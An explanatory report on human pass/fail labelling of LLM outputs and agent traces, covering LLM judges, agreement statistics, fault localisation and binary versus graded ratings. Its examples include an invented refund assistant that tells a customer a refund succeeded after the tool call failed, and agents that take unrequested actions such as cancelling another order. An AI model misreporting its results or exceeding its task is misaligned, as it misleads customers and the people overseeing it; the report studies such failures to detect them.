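# Pass/fail labelling of AI outputs by people, and how the labels shape automated evaluation

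## What is labelled, and what the labels are for

Pass/fail labelling is a way of evaluating software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person reads the software's output, marks it as acceptable or unacceptable, and usually adds a short reason. Teams often start this way because they do not yet know how their product fails. They keep using the labels long afterwards to list the common kinds of failure, build and test automatic checks, estimate how often the product fails, and decide what to change in its prompt, the written instructions given to the model.

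Human checking of some kind is common even in finished products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents, which are LLM systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. Of the 31 respondents with deployed systems who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a language model as a grader and 42% used fixed rules. The sample is small, and pass/fail labelling is only one form of human checking.

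### The refund assistant

In this invented example, an online shop's support assistant handles refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The assistant looks up the order, retrieves the shop's refund policy, calls a program that issues refunds, and replies that £40 is on its way. That reply is the *output*, what the system returns in response to one request. The *trace* is the full record of the run: the messages, every call to the model, every call to a tool such as the refund program, the retrieved policy and the final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, and makers of logging software differ on what counts as one trace.

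Suppose the trace shows that the refund program returned an error but the assistant announced the refund anyway. The reader marks the trace "fail". This mark is the *label*, and it is coarse because there are only two categories. The reader also writes a *note* beside the label: "Told the customer the refund had gone through, but the tool call failed." Some practitioners call the note a critique.

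An *evaluator* is any automated check that returns a verdict on an output or a trace. (Anthropic's word is "grader", which also covers people.) A *code check* is an evaluator that runs as an ordinary program, with no model in it. It could confirm that the refund program reported success before the assistant replied, or that the refund did not exceed the price paid. Other questions, such as whether the assistant explained a refusal clearly, require reading. For these, a team can give a language model a prompt containing the question and the relevant parts of the trace, and ask for a pass or a fail. A model used this way is an *LLM judge*.

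### Product evaluation and public benchmarks

Much of the published testing of AI is about models in general. Benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions across many subjects, test every model on the same tasks so that buyers and researchers can compare them. Testing the refund assistant is different because a failure can come from the model, the prompt, the policy database, the refund program or the code that joins them.

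*AI Evals*, a guide that Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar maintain, based on a course they have taught to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, illustrates this with an assistant that cancels orders. The assistant's builders need to know whether it picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on a graduate-level science test gives them little information about this because the test doesn't involve their systems.

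Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build LLM products. Several consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite to evaluate their product, and one described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Most relied on human judgement, in several forms.

### Five kinds of human judgement

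The reader of the kettle trace could have recorded something other than "fail".

A *graded rating* places the output on a scale, such as two out of five. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a designer who was building a creative-writing assistant. She ran similar prompts for different characters, marked each result out of ten in a large spreadsheet, and looked at which prompt did best. Unlike a pass/fail label, a rating records degree, but it is disputed whether people use the points of a scale consistently.

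A *pairwise preference* records which of two outputs the reader thinks is better. The reader might prefer the warmer of two replies to the kettle customer, even though both announce a refund that never happened. Preferences can therefore rank systems without showing whether any of them is good enough. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to Elo ratings, which rank models by combining many such preferences.

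With a *per-criterion checklist*, the reader gives a separate verdict on each *criterion*, a stated requirement that an output can meet or miss. Anthropic sketches one for a refund task. The agent must show empathy, explain the resolution clearly and base its answer on the retrieved policy. It must also carry out an identity check, process a refund under a set limit and send a confirmation message. Anthropic's list is for automated graders, but a person could fill it in too. The kettle trace might pass on empathy and fail on the refund.

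A *free-text note* can record an observation without a verdict. More often it accompanies a label, and the two can conflict. In an example from Husain's earlier guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an assistant cancels a flight on request and sends a confirmation. The expert passes it because the customer got what they asked for, but writes in the note that the assistant should have asked before cancelling.

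The note matters because a label alone does not show what went wrong. An interviewee working on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that binary feedback was not particularly useful for a product that fails in very specific ways. The interviewee was referring to thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for end users, who seldom explain their ratings. Another team had responded by adding a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction, a low-effort substitute for the note.

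### The labelling loop

Teams use labels to find out how a system fails and how often. The team usually starts by collecting traces, from real customers if there are any. A new product has none, so the team invents customer requests and runs them through the actual system. Someone who knows the domain, perhaps the head of customer service in the shop's case, then reads the traces and gives each one a label and a note. The team sorts the notes on the failures into named groups, or *failure types*, such as "announced a refund that had not gone through", and counts the traces in each.

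The team uses the counts to help decide what to repair. If customers complain of long replies and the prompt never asked for short ones, adding a sentence to the prompt may be enough. Husain and Shankar advise making such repairs first and building automated evaluators only for failures that persist. The team writes a code check if a rule can detect the failure, and uses an LLM judge if detecting it takes judgement. The judge can be wrong, so the team first runs it on traces that the person has already labelled and compares the verdicts. The team then runs it on the thousands of traces that nobody will read.

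After that the team collects fresh traces and starts again. *AI Evals* recommends a new round after any significant change, such as a new feature or a switch of model, and gives two to four weeks as a typical interval. Another reason to repeat the work is that the labeller's standard tends to shift with reading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this effect criteria drift.

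Accounts of the loop differ in the order of the steps. In Husain's earlier guide, the team builds one general judge from the expert's labels and then sorts the failures. *AI Evals* puts the sorting first and recommends a separate judge for each failure type, on the grounds that a judge looking for many kinds of error at once is hard to align with human labels. Practitioners agree more about the importance of reading outputs. Husain and Shankar report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects, and expect most of that effort to go into understanding failures. Eugene Yan argues in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* that automated evaluators help a team scale its monitoring but cannot compensate if the team stops looking at outputs.

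### Where the method comes from

Machine learning engineers have long counted failures, a practice called error analysis. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) explains it with an app that recognises cats but sometimes mistakes dogs for them. An engineer wants to spend a month improving the app's performance on dogs. Ng advises first looking at 100 pictures the app got wrong and using a spreadsheet to record the kinds of mistake in each, with comments. If the app is 90% accurate, fixing every dog error would raise accuracy to at most 90.5% if dogs account for 5% of the errors, or 95% if they account for half. At a minute per picture, the review takes under two hours.

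Ng's engineer has an advantage over the shop, however. Somebody has already recorded which pictures contain cats, so a program can pick out the mistakes. No such record exists for replies to angry customers, so a pass/fail label on each trace has to serve instead. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, a later letter about agents, Ng observes that one first has to decide what counts as an error, and that there are far more ways to be wrong. An agent that processes invoices can misread the due date, the amount or the currency, or confuse the payer's address with the biller's.

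The practice of writing notes, by contrast, comes from social science, where researchers who work with interviews have long attached short descriptions, or codes, to passages of text and then grouped the codes into themes. A standard reference is *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (Glaser and Strauss, 1967). Pan and colleagues analysed their own interviews in this way. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, apply the procedure to traces and keep its terms, "open coding" for writing the notes and "axial coding" for grouping them.

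### Comparing a judge with the labels

To check an evaluator against human labels, a team sorts every trace by the human's verdict and the evaluator's. Suppose the head of customer service labels 100 refund traces and fails 10 of them. An LLM judge then grades the same 100, failing 8 of those 10 and 5 of the 90 that the human passed.

| | Human: fail | Human: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: fail** | 8 | 5 | 13 |
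| **Judge: pass** | 2 | 85 | 87 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The simplest summary is *accuracy*, or raw agreement, which is the share of traces on which the two verdicts match. Here it is (8 + 85) / 100 = 93%. A judge that passed every trace without reading it would still score 90%, because it would agree with the human on all 90 passes, but it would find no failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* notes that such a judge would also report a 100% pass rate whatever the product's true quality. Raw agreement is less misleading when failures are common. Husain used it when building a judge for an assistant that wrote database queries, because about half of the examples were failures and passing every example would have scored only about 50%.

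Two rates, each computed within one column of the table, separate what accuracy mixes together. The *catch rate* is the share of human-labelled failures that the evaluator also fails:

catch rate = 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%

The *false alarm rate* is the share of human-labelled passes that the evaluator fails:

false alarm rate = 5 / (5 + 85) ≈ 5.6%

Describing a judge takes both its catch rate and its false alarm rate. A judge that passes everything raises no false alarms but catches no failures, while one that fails everything catches every failure but raises a false alarm on every good trace. Although the false alarm rate in the example is low, good traces far outnumber bad ones, so someone following up the judge's failures would find that 5 of the 13 flagged traces, or 38%, are good by the human's standard.

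A single figure that allows for lucky agreement is *Cohen's kappa*. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept their own proportion of fails but handed them out without regard to the other:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The human fails 10% of traces and the judge 13%. By chance they would both fail 0.10 × 0.13 = 1.3% of traces and both pass 0.90 × 0.87 = 78.3%, so p_e is 0.796. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796), or about 0.66. Perfect agreement gives 1, and passing every trace gives 0 despite 90% accuracy. Pan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.636 among human annotators who sorted survey answers into fields of application, but the comparison is loose because kappa depends on the task and on how common each category is. Kappa also does not show whether a judge tends to pass traces that the human failed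 or fail traces that the human passed.

Language models used as judges can approve nearly everything they assess. Jain and colleagues had 14 models, none newer than 2025, assess AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge could miss most of it and still have high accuracy. A judge that caught 25% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4% of the valid feedback would agree with the experts about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also wrongly rejected the most valid feedback, and its rates imply an accuracy of only about 82%. A team choosing by accuracy would have rejected it in favour of judges that missed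 three quarters of the invalid feedback. The experiment covers one task, and newer models may do better, but high accuracy can hide a low catch rate wherever failures are rare.

### What "positive" means

The standard statistical names for these rates can be confusing, because the meaning of "true positive rate" depends on which verdict counts as positive, and authors choose differently. In *AI Evals* a positive is a failure, as in a medical test that looks for disease, while in *judgy*, a software library from the same course, a positive is a pass. The refund judge has a true positive rate of 80% under the first convention and 94% (85 of 90) under the second.

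| Source | "Positive" means | Name for the catch rate | Name for the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Evals* | fail | true positive rate, recall | 1 − true negative rate |
| *judgy* | pass | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| Shankar and colleagues | pass | coverage | false failure rate |
| Jain and colleagues | pass ("valid") | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
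| *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | pass ("correct") | specificity | 1 − sensitivity |

"Catch rate" and "false alarm rate" avoid the ambiguity because both always count traces that the evaluator marks as fail. Where this report must use "positive", the word means that a failure is present.

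## What a pass or a fail says about an answer or an agent's run

When the head of customer service marks the kettle trace "fail", the label means that the run, judged on the whole record, was not good enough by the shop's requirements. That label depends on four choices: the *unit* (what is being judged), the *threshold* (how good it has to be), the *point of view* (whose requirements count) and the *context* (what the labeller can see). Two careful people who make one of these choices differently can give the same conversation opposite labels.

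### How each choice can change the verdict

The kettle run passes if the unit is the final reply, which is polite, names the amount and answers the customer, but it fails if the unit is the whole trace, because the refund program returned an error. A unit can also end too early. If the assistant transfers a customer to a human colleague without passing on the order number, the customer has to explain everything again, but a trace that stops at the transfer looks fine. *AI Evals* recommends following the trace until someone has met the customer's need or the session ends, because many failures occur around handovers.

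The threshold matters most for outputs of middling quality. If an assistant handles a refund correctly but takes four paragraphs to confirm it, a shop that cares only about correct payments would pass it, while a shop that has promised brief replies would fail it. The label shows whether an output met the threshold but not by how much, so a slightly wordy reply and an insulting one can get the same label.

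The customer and the shop judge an answer differently when they want different things. If the assistant refunds a kettle that the customer admits to dropping, the customer is delighted but the shop loses £40. *AI Evals* tells labellers to write down anything that seems wrong from the user's perspective. A labeller who followed that instruction literally would miss this failure, so anyone who judges on the shop's behalf also has to consider its policy.

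An experiment on LLM judges shows the effect of context. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) hired people to write pairs of closely related computer tasks and record themselves doing each one. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other task's instruction, although the work on screen is competent either way. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B passed about 99% of the recordings in both groups. With the instruction but only the final screenshot, a judge reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 49%, where guessing gives 50%. The shop's labeller is in a similar position without the refund policy, because the same refusal can be right under one policy and wrong under another.

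### Why a pass carries more information than a fail

Suppose the shop requires the assistant to do five things in every refund conversation: check the customer's identity, follow the refund policy, pay the right amount, report the result truthfully and explain it clearly. If a trace must meet all five criteria to pass, a pass is a claim that it met them all. A fail is the weaker claim that it missed at least one.

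Overall pass rates can therefore look poor even when each criterion looks healthy. If the assistant meets each criterion on 90% of traces, and missing one has no bearing on missing another, then

overall pass rate = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

About 41% of traces fail overall, although the assistant misses no single criterion on more than 10% of them. Eliminating one of the five faults would raise the overall pass rate only to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To reach a 90% overall pass rate, the assistant would have to meet each criterion about 97.9% of the time.

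Real criteria are seldom independent. An assistant that retrieves the wrong policy may well pay the wrong amount too. Given the separate pass rates, the overall rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no trace has more than one fault, to 90%, if all five faults always occur in the same traces. The team has to count the traces that pass all five criteria to find the actual rate.

A fail label alone also does little to narrow down the fault. With independent criteria, about 33 of every 100 traces miss exactly one criterion and about 8 miss more than one. A failed trace still meets any given criterion about 76% of the time, so an engineer who knows only that a trace failed has no particular reason to suspect, say, the identity check. Separate labels for each criterion would show which ones the trace missed, but 100 traces would then need 500 verdicts. A note beside the overall label is a quicker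 substitute. For automated checks, where extra verdicts take less effort, *AI Evals* recommends a "pass-all rate", the share of examples that pass every check, with the rate for each check available underneath.

A pass implies that every criterion is met only if the labeller treats each one as a requirement. In the flight-cancellation example from Husain's earlier guide, the expert passed the run but noted that the assistant should have asked first, so asking was a preference at that point. The list of criteria may also be incomplete. *AI Evals* describes a support agent that escalates refunds to a human, as the policy requires. The team has to read several conversations before it realises that customers find the process frustrating. Such a trace could meet every written criterion and still deserve a fail.

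### When tests pass and maintainers refuse

In software engineering, a pass can mean two different things, and researchers have measured the difference. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and the patch passes if a set of tests then succeeds. In a working project, the patch would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the code.

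METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these two standards. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written a patch, they either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

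The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been accepted before. METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Test pass rates were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates.

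Both verdicts are on the same patch, but the maintainers applied more criteria. They rejected some patches for poor style or for breaking other code, and others for not properly fixing the reported problem, a failure the tests had missed. The tests therefore covered only part of what the maintainers required.

Among 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, the maintainers found valid work on only one problem. But tests can be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a pull request's tests to check one specific change, so a different but correct solution may fail them.

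METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or solutions. Contamination could inflate the test scores but does not explain why maintainers rejected patches that had passed.

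### Hard cases

Some disputes over labels disappear once a team decides what success means. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. *Task completion* requires only that the goal is met at the end of the run. *Policy-compliant completion* also requires that the agent had authority for every action and broke no standing rule along the way. *Safe termination* covers runs in which the agent properly stops before reaching the goal, by declining or by calling in a person.

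Suppose the assistant refunds the correct £40 to the right customer but never checks who they are. The task is complete and this customer has no complaint, but without the check, the next refund could go to a thief. The run fails under policy-compliant completion. *AI Evals* similarly allows even a well-formed tool call to count as a failure if the user didn't approve it or a necessary check never took place. If the assistant instead makes a harmless detour, such as opening the wrong order, noticing and then opening the right one, the shop can reasonably pass the run and mention the detour in the note.

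An agent can also reach the goal but do damage on the way. Lù and colleagues sort failed runs into three types, partly by what it would take to put things right. The refund examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Boundary | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Mistake | The agent does not achieve the core action or target | The customer never receives the money |
| Bad Side Effect | The agent achieves the goal, but an unrequested action creates cost, risk, exposure or cleanup | The refund arrives, and the assistant also cancels another order |
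| Misunderstanding | The agent misreads a detail or constraint, without external harm | The assistant sends the requested summary in the wrong format |

In one of their recordings, a project-management task ends with a message in the wrong Slack channel. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the run a pass and GPT-5.5 judged it a fail. Side effects were also the type that judges identified least often. GPT-5.5 did best of the ten judges that could inspect recordings with tools, but it correctly failed and classified only 24% of the side-effect cases, compared with 78% of critical mistakes and 73% of misunderstandings. It may have failed some of the remaining cases but assigned them the wrong type. The researchers did not measure how well independent human annotators agree on the types, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the categories themselves.

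An assistant can pass without giving the customer what they asked for. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days and the customer bought a kettle three years ago, a polite refusal is a pass. The refusal could still fail on another criterion, for example if the assistant gives a false reason.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. *AI Evals* describes an agent that tells a customer their order has shipped but cannot fetch the tracking link. The guide advises recording the problem anyway, because the label concerns the product and the fix may be ordinary engineering. Assigning blame too early can mislead. Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, has human labels for the agent responsible and the decisive step. Wang and colleagues searched its logs and found that in 26 of the 58 runs from one system, a model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating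 agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. "Fail" was correct for all of them, but an engineer who relied on the labelers' attribution would have worked on the wrong component.

Borderline outputs show where labellers set the threshold for a pass. METR's maintainers judged the previously accepted human patches to be, on average, about 90% of the way to acceptable, yet asked for changes on roughly a third of them. Much of the disagreement was evidently over the small remaining gap. A team can write down how it settled a borderline case and apply the same ruling next time, although standards also change, and labellers disagree for other reasons.

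Trivial and serious failures receive the same label. An assistant that forgets its greeting in ten conversations has a higher failure rate than one that pays a stranger in four out of the same total. *AI Evals* suggests grouping checks by seriousness and reporting separate pass-all rates, one for failures that should block a release and another for those the team can tolerate.

### Allowing "unsure"

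A labeller may be undecided because evidence is missing, as when the log does not show whether a refund went through. More context can resolve this. A labeller may also have all the evidence but be unsure of the standard, perhaps because nobody has decided whether the assistant must apologise. Whoever owns the standard then needs to decide. If a team offers an "unsure" button, labellers who use it should note which problem they met.

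The extra category also complicates the failure rate. Suppose the labeller passes 84 traces, fails 10 and is unsure about 6. The rate is 10% if all the unsure traces are passes and 16% if they are all failures. Leaving them out gives 10 / 94, or 10.6%, which is accurate only if the unsure traces fail about as often as the rest. They probably fail more often, since something about them made the labeller hesitate.

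Leaving out doubtful cases can change a dataset considerably. Lù and colleagues began with 850 recordings that were meant to be successes, but excluded 327 of them (38%) because reviewers had concerns they could not resolve. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but in practice judges may encounter successes that are less clear-cut.

Another option is to require a pass or a fail and record confidence separately. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded confidence separately in *Repair or Resample?*, where annotators diagnosed 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. "High" meant that the trace directly supported the diagnosis and no alternative had comparable support, while "low" meant that there was too little evidence to defend a diagnosis. Confidence did not count as a vote. For the shop, a low-confidence mark would flag a trace for a second reading, and every trace would still be included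 when calculating the failure rate.

### Outcome labels and step labels

The median recording in AgentHorizon has 121 steps. From a failing verdict on a run that long, a team learns that something needs repair but not where. An *outcome label* is a verdict on the whole run, while a *step label* either gives a verdict on a single action or picks out one action as the mistake. A run can recover from a bad step, and a series of individually sensible steps can still miss the goal.

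*AI Evals* recommends starting with the outcome. The labeller treats the agent as a black box, reads the messages the user saw and decides whether the agent met the user's goal. Once the team knows which workflows fail most, it looks at individual steps. For the order-cancelling assistant, the team might separately check the choice of tool, the order number, the tool's response and the order's new status.

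For a failed run, the guide advises noting only the first failure at first. If the assistant opens the wrong order, it may then consult the policy for the wrong product, work out the wrong refund and send a misleading reply. Correcting the lookup may remove all four faults. Recording only the first failure also saves time and keeps one early mistake from inflating the counts of later ones. A team can then count failures by the last step that worked and the step where the first failure appeared. In one example from the guide, 12 failures occur between writing a database query and running it, while another transition has only 2.

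The rule can hide independent faults. Wang and colleagues had an LLM annotate 95 failed runs in detail, and in 34 of them it recorded a second, causally independent fault that also contributed to the failure. *AI Evals* therefore lets experienced labellers record several independent failures per trace.

The rule concerns the first failure a reader *observes*. *AI Evals* advises teams to decide which problems to fix before looking for causes, which is sensible partly because causes are hard to find by reading.

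### How well people and models find the faulty step

Trained readers with a written procedure often agree on which step of a run was faulty. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) annotated coding agents' runs by working backwards. The annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, asks which earlier decision led to it, and repeats this until the preceding steps contain no error. On a 15% sample that two people annotated independently, Cohen's kappa for the faulty step was 0.73. These annotators also had the reference solution and could run the software to check doubtful cases, which someone reading support conversations usually cannot do.

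Luan and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the earliest step at which an error was both correctable and connected to the failure. All three picked the same step in 74% of the 536 runs, and at least two did in 96%. They agreed less often on the complete diagnosis, which included every category that applied, the main category, the step and its type. All three gave the same diagnosis in only 39% of runs. A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and the three diagnoses and made the final decision. That decision matched all three diagnoses in 35% of runs and none of them in 19%. The fourth annotator changed 23 of the 210 diagnoses on which the first three had agreed.

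Models have been better at judging outcomes than at locating errors. Lù and colleagues report that every judge in AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent runs, had a precision below 70%, so more than 30% of the runs that a judge called successful were not. On a separate benchmark of their own, GPT-5.5 with tools reached a balanced accuracy of 81% on the harder part and 93% on the easier part, though the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. Li and colleagues gave three 2025 models the raw logs of coding runs and asked them to identify the incorrect steps. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of their answers that were right with the share of incorrect steps they found, ranged from 16% to 19%. Organising each log into a tree of states and changes raised the scores to between 46% and 48%.

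Readers can agree on the cause of a failure and still be wrong. In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, the LLM annotator used by Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the error earlier than the human label did, typically by three steps. Often a plan already contained the wrong assumption, and the human had chosen a later step that followed from it. But the criteria differed slightly, since the human labels mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while the LLM looked for the earliest deviation that led to it.

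Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested step labels by experiment. They ran a coding agent on 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks and selected 47 failed runs. For each one they rebuilt the state of the computer after various steps and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the *prefix value*:

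V(t) = probability of success, given the run up to step t and the steps still allowed

The *drop* at a step is V(t − 1) − V(t). If the value falls from 0.6 after step 11 to 0.1 after step 12, step 12 caused most of the loss, even if it looks fine in the log. Measuring one run took 331 continuations on average.

The researchers then asked six models and one person to mark the first mistake in each run, or say there was none. The person, who had a background in software engineering, read 40 runs without knowing that 30 had failed and 10 had succeeded. The table shows results for the person and the five larger models. Its last column gives the number of labels that fell within the short stretch of steps containing the largest drop.

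| Reader | Failed runs with "no mistake" | Successful runs with a mistake marked | Labels at the largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 34 |

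The person rarely found fault with a successful run but saw no mistake in almost a quarter of the failures. The two GPT-6 models found a mistake in nearly every run. A mistake marked in a successful run may be real, since agents can recover from errors. None of the readers was good at finding the largest drop in value. Of the person's 23 labels, 18 came after that drop, including 10 when the agent had little chance of success left. The researchers measured the value before and after 10 of the person's labels, and at 5 of them it did not fall.

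The largest drop tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, usually at an ordinary step such as reading a file. The four main judges, all from OpenAI, put 31% of their labels on code edits, although edits made up 6% of the decisive steps. They were marking the step where the agent wrote down a wrong idea that it had already adopted.

The table is a limited measure of human judgement because it includes only one person and the reference is imprecise. In simulations, the full procedure identified the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. Prefix value also depends on the agent, so a reader may correctly identify a mistake that doesn't lower the chance of success because this agent usually recovers from it. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell over many steps and no single drop made up half of the loss, so there is no good answer to which step was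 the faulty one.

The usefulness of an imprecise step label depends on what the team does with it. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measured values would raise its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting wherever a judge had marked a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. Luan and colleagues had more success with approximate locations. Their automated method looks for symptoms such as repeated actions, replays the recorded run up to a suspicious step and adds guidance about the symptom there. One such attempt repaired 20% of the 536 failures, compared with 4% when the intervention came at a random step and at most 7% for up to three complete reruns. The method chose the steps without using the human labels, so the result only indirectly supports labelling steps by hand.

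A team can often test a suspected cause of a failure without generating hundreds of continuations. *AI Evals* describes a shopping bot that gives the wrong return policy in the fourth turn of a conversation, and suggests asking it the same question without the earlier turns. If the answer is still wrong, those turns did not cause the error, and the team can look at how the bot retrieves the policy.

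## The case for and against starting with two categories

Once a team has decided what a pass requires, it still has to decide whether to offer labellers any other grades. Engineers often want a scale of 1 to 5 because they expect it to carry more information and to show gradual improvement. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), an answer on Husain's website, recommends pass or fail instead and gives four reasons:

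- A labeller with two options has to decide, while one with five can avoid a hard decision by choosing the middle.
- Labellers use neighbouring points, such as 3 and 4, inconsistently.
- Pass/fail labels are quicker because nobody spends time choosing between a 3 and a 4.
- Scales need larger samples to show a statistical difference.

People who defend two categories often add that the decision is binary anyway. The shop will either release its new prompt or keep the old one.

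The four reasons come from practical experience, and hamel.dev cites no studies for them. Survey researchers have tested the claim about speed and largely confirm it, but they disagree about consistency. The claim about sample size is usually wrong, because a pass/fail label discards information, so the team needs more labels. There is little direct evidence on whether two categories make people decide more carefully.

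### Experience from two companies

The grocery-delivery company Instacart compared the formats on a task close to the refund assistant's. *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* (Wu, 2025), a post on the company's website, describes an LLM judge that reads whole support conversations and answers true or false on criteria in five areas, such as answer correctness and compliance. The team found that these verdicts were more consistent than scores from 1 to 10, matched human judgement more closely, and required less work on the judge's prompt. The post gives no figures for the comparison, and the result may not apply to people because it concerns how a model uses a scale.

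Instacart's subjective criteria were still hard to apply with only two categories. People disagreed about whether an answer was concise, and the automated judge was often stricter than they were. The team kept conciseness only as a rough check for large changes.

Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, chose a different number of categories for each criterion. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes a dataset in which five people judged each model-written reply against one by a professional writer. In paid pilots, the researchers tried several ways of asking whether a reply was reasonable, including non-binary scales and comparisons between two replies. The annotators thought a reply either made sense or didn't, and they struggled to rank two that both did, so the researchers made this criterion binary. They kept five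 points for similarity of content but cut similarity of style to three because annotators found five confusing.

The pilots suggest that the right number of categories depends on what the label measures. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) argues that two categories are appropriate in psychological tests when the thing measured really comes in two kinds, but that researchers should test for this and not assume it. A refund either went through or it didn't, so "pass" and "fail" lose nothing, but they lose detail about the clarity of the explanation, which varies by degree.

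### How much time two categories save

In *Quick, simple and reliable*, Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011) asked 148 Australian students to rate six fast-food chains on eleven attributes. The students answered yes or no the first time and used a six-point scale a week later. They took less time on the yes/no version and found it less complex. Practice should have helped them with the later version, so the order probably doesn't explain the result. An earlier study the researchers cite found that binary answers took about half as long as ratings or rankings.

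Dolnicar and Grün (2005), in *Answer format effects revisited*, found that people completed binary questions faster, although they considered all the formats equally simple. Dolnicar and Leisch (2012), in *One legacy of Mazanec*, compared yes/no answers with a seven-point scale, using a separate group of 100 people for each. The yes/no group was again faster, and its answers were more stable and more valid.

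These respondents already had opinions about fast food, whereas a labeller has to read a trace before judging it. If reading takes three minutes, writing the note takes 30 seconds, and choosing a label takes 5 seconds with two categories or 15 seconds with five, the whole job takes 215 seconds with two categories and 225 with five. Pass/fail labelling is then only about 5% faster, even though the choice itself is three times as fast. The saving would be larger if several people met to argue over each grade.

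### The cost in sample size

Suppose the assistant's explanations vary continuously in quality, and the labeller forms an impression of each one. A pass/fail label records only which side of a cutoff the impression falls on, not how far from it.

The size of this loss has a standard formula, which assumes that the impressions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

share of information kept = h² / [p(1 − p)]

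Here p is the pass rate and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff. If half the explanations pass, h is 0.399 and the share is 0.399² / 0.25, or about 64%. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that splitting a variable at its mean reduces statistical power (the chance of detecting a real relationship) as much as discarding 38% of the cases. MacCallum and colleagues put the equivalent loss at about 36% of cases. In their example, a test on 50 cases had an 84% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40. Splitting the variable reduced that chance to 63%, the same as using 32 unsplit cases.

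If each pass/fail label is worth 0.62 to 0.64 of a fine-grained rating, a labeller needs about 1.6 pass/fail labels to match one rating (1 / 0.62 = 1.61 and 1 / 0.64 = 1.56). At equal noise, pass/fail labelling must therefore be about 1.6 times as fast to give the same statistical power for the same working time. Binary survey questions that take half as long would be fast enough, but the trace labeller who saves ten seconds in 225 would not.

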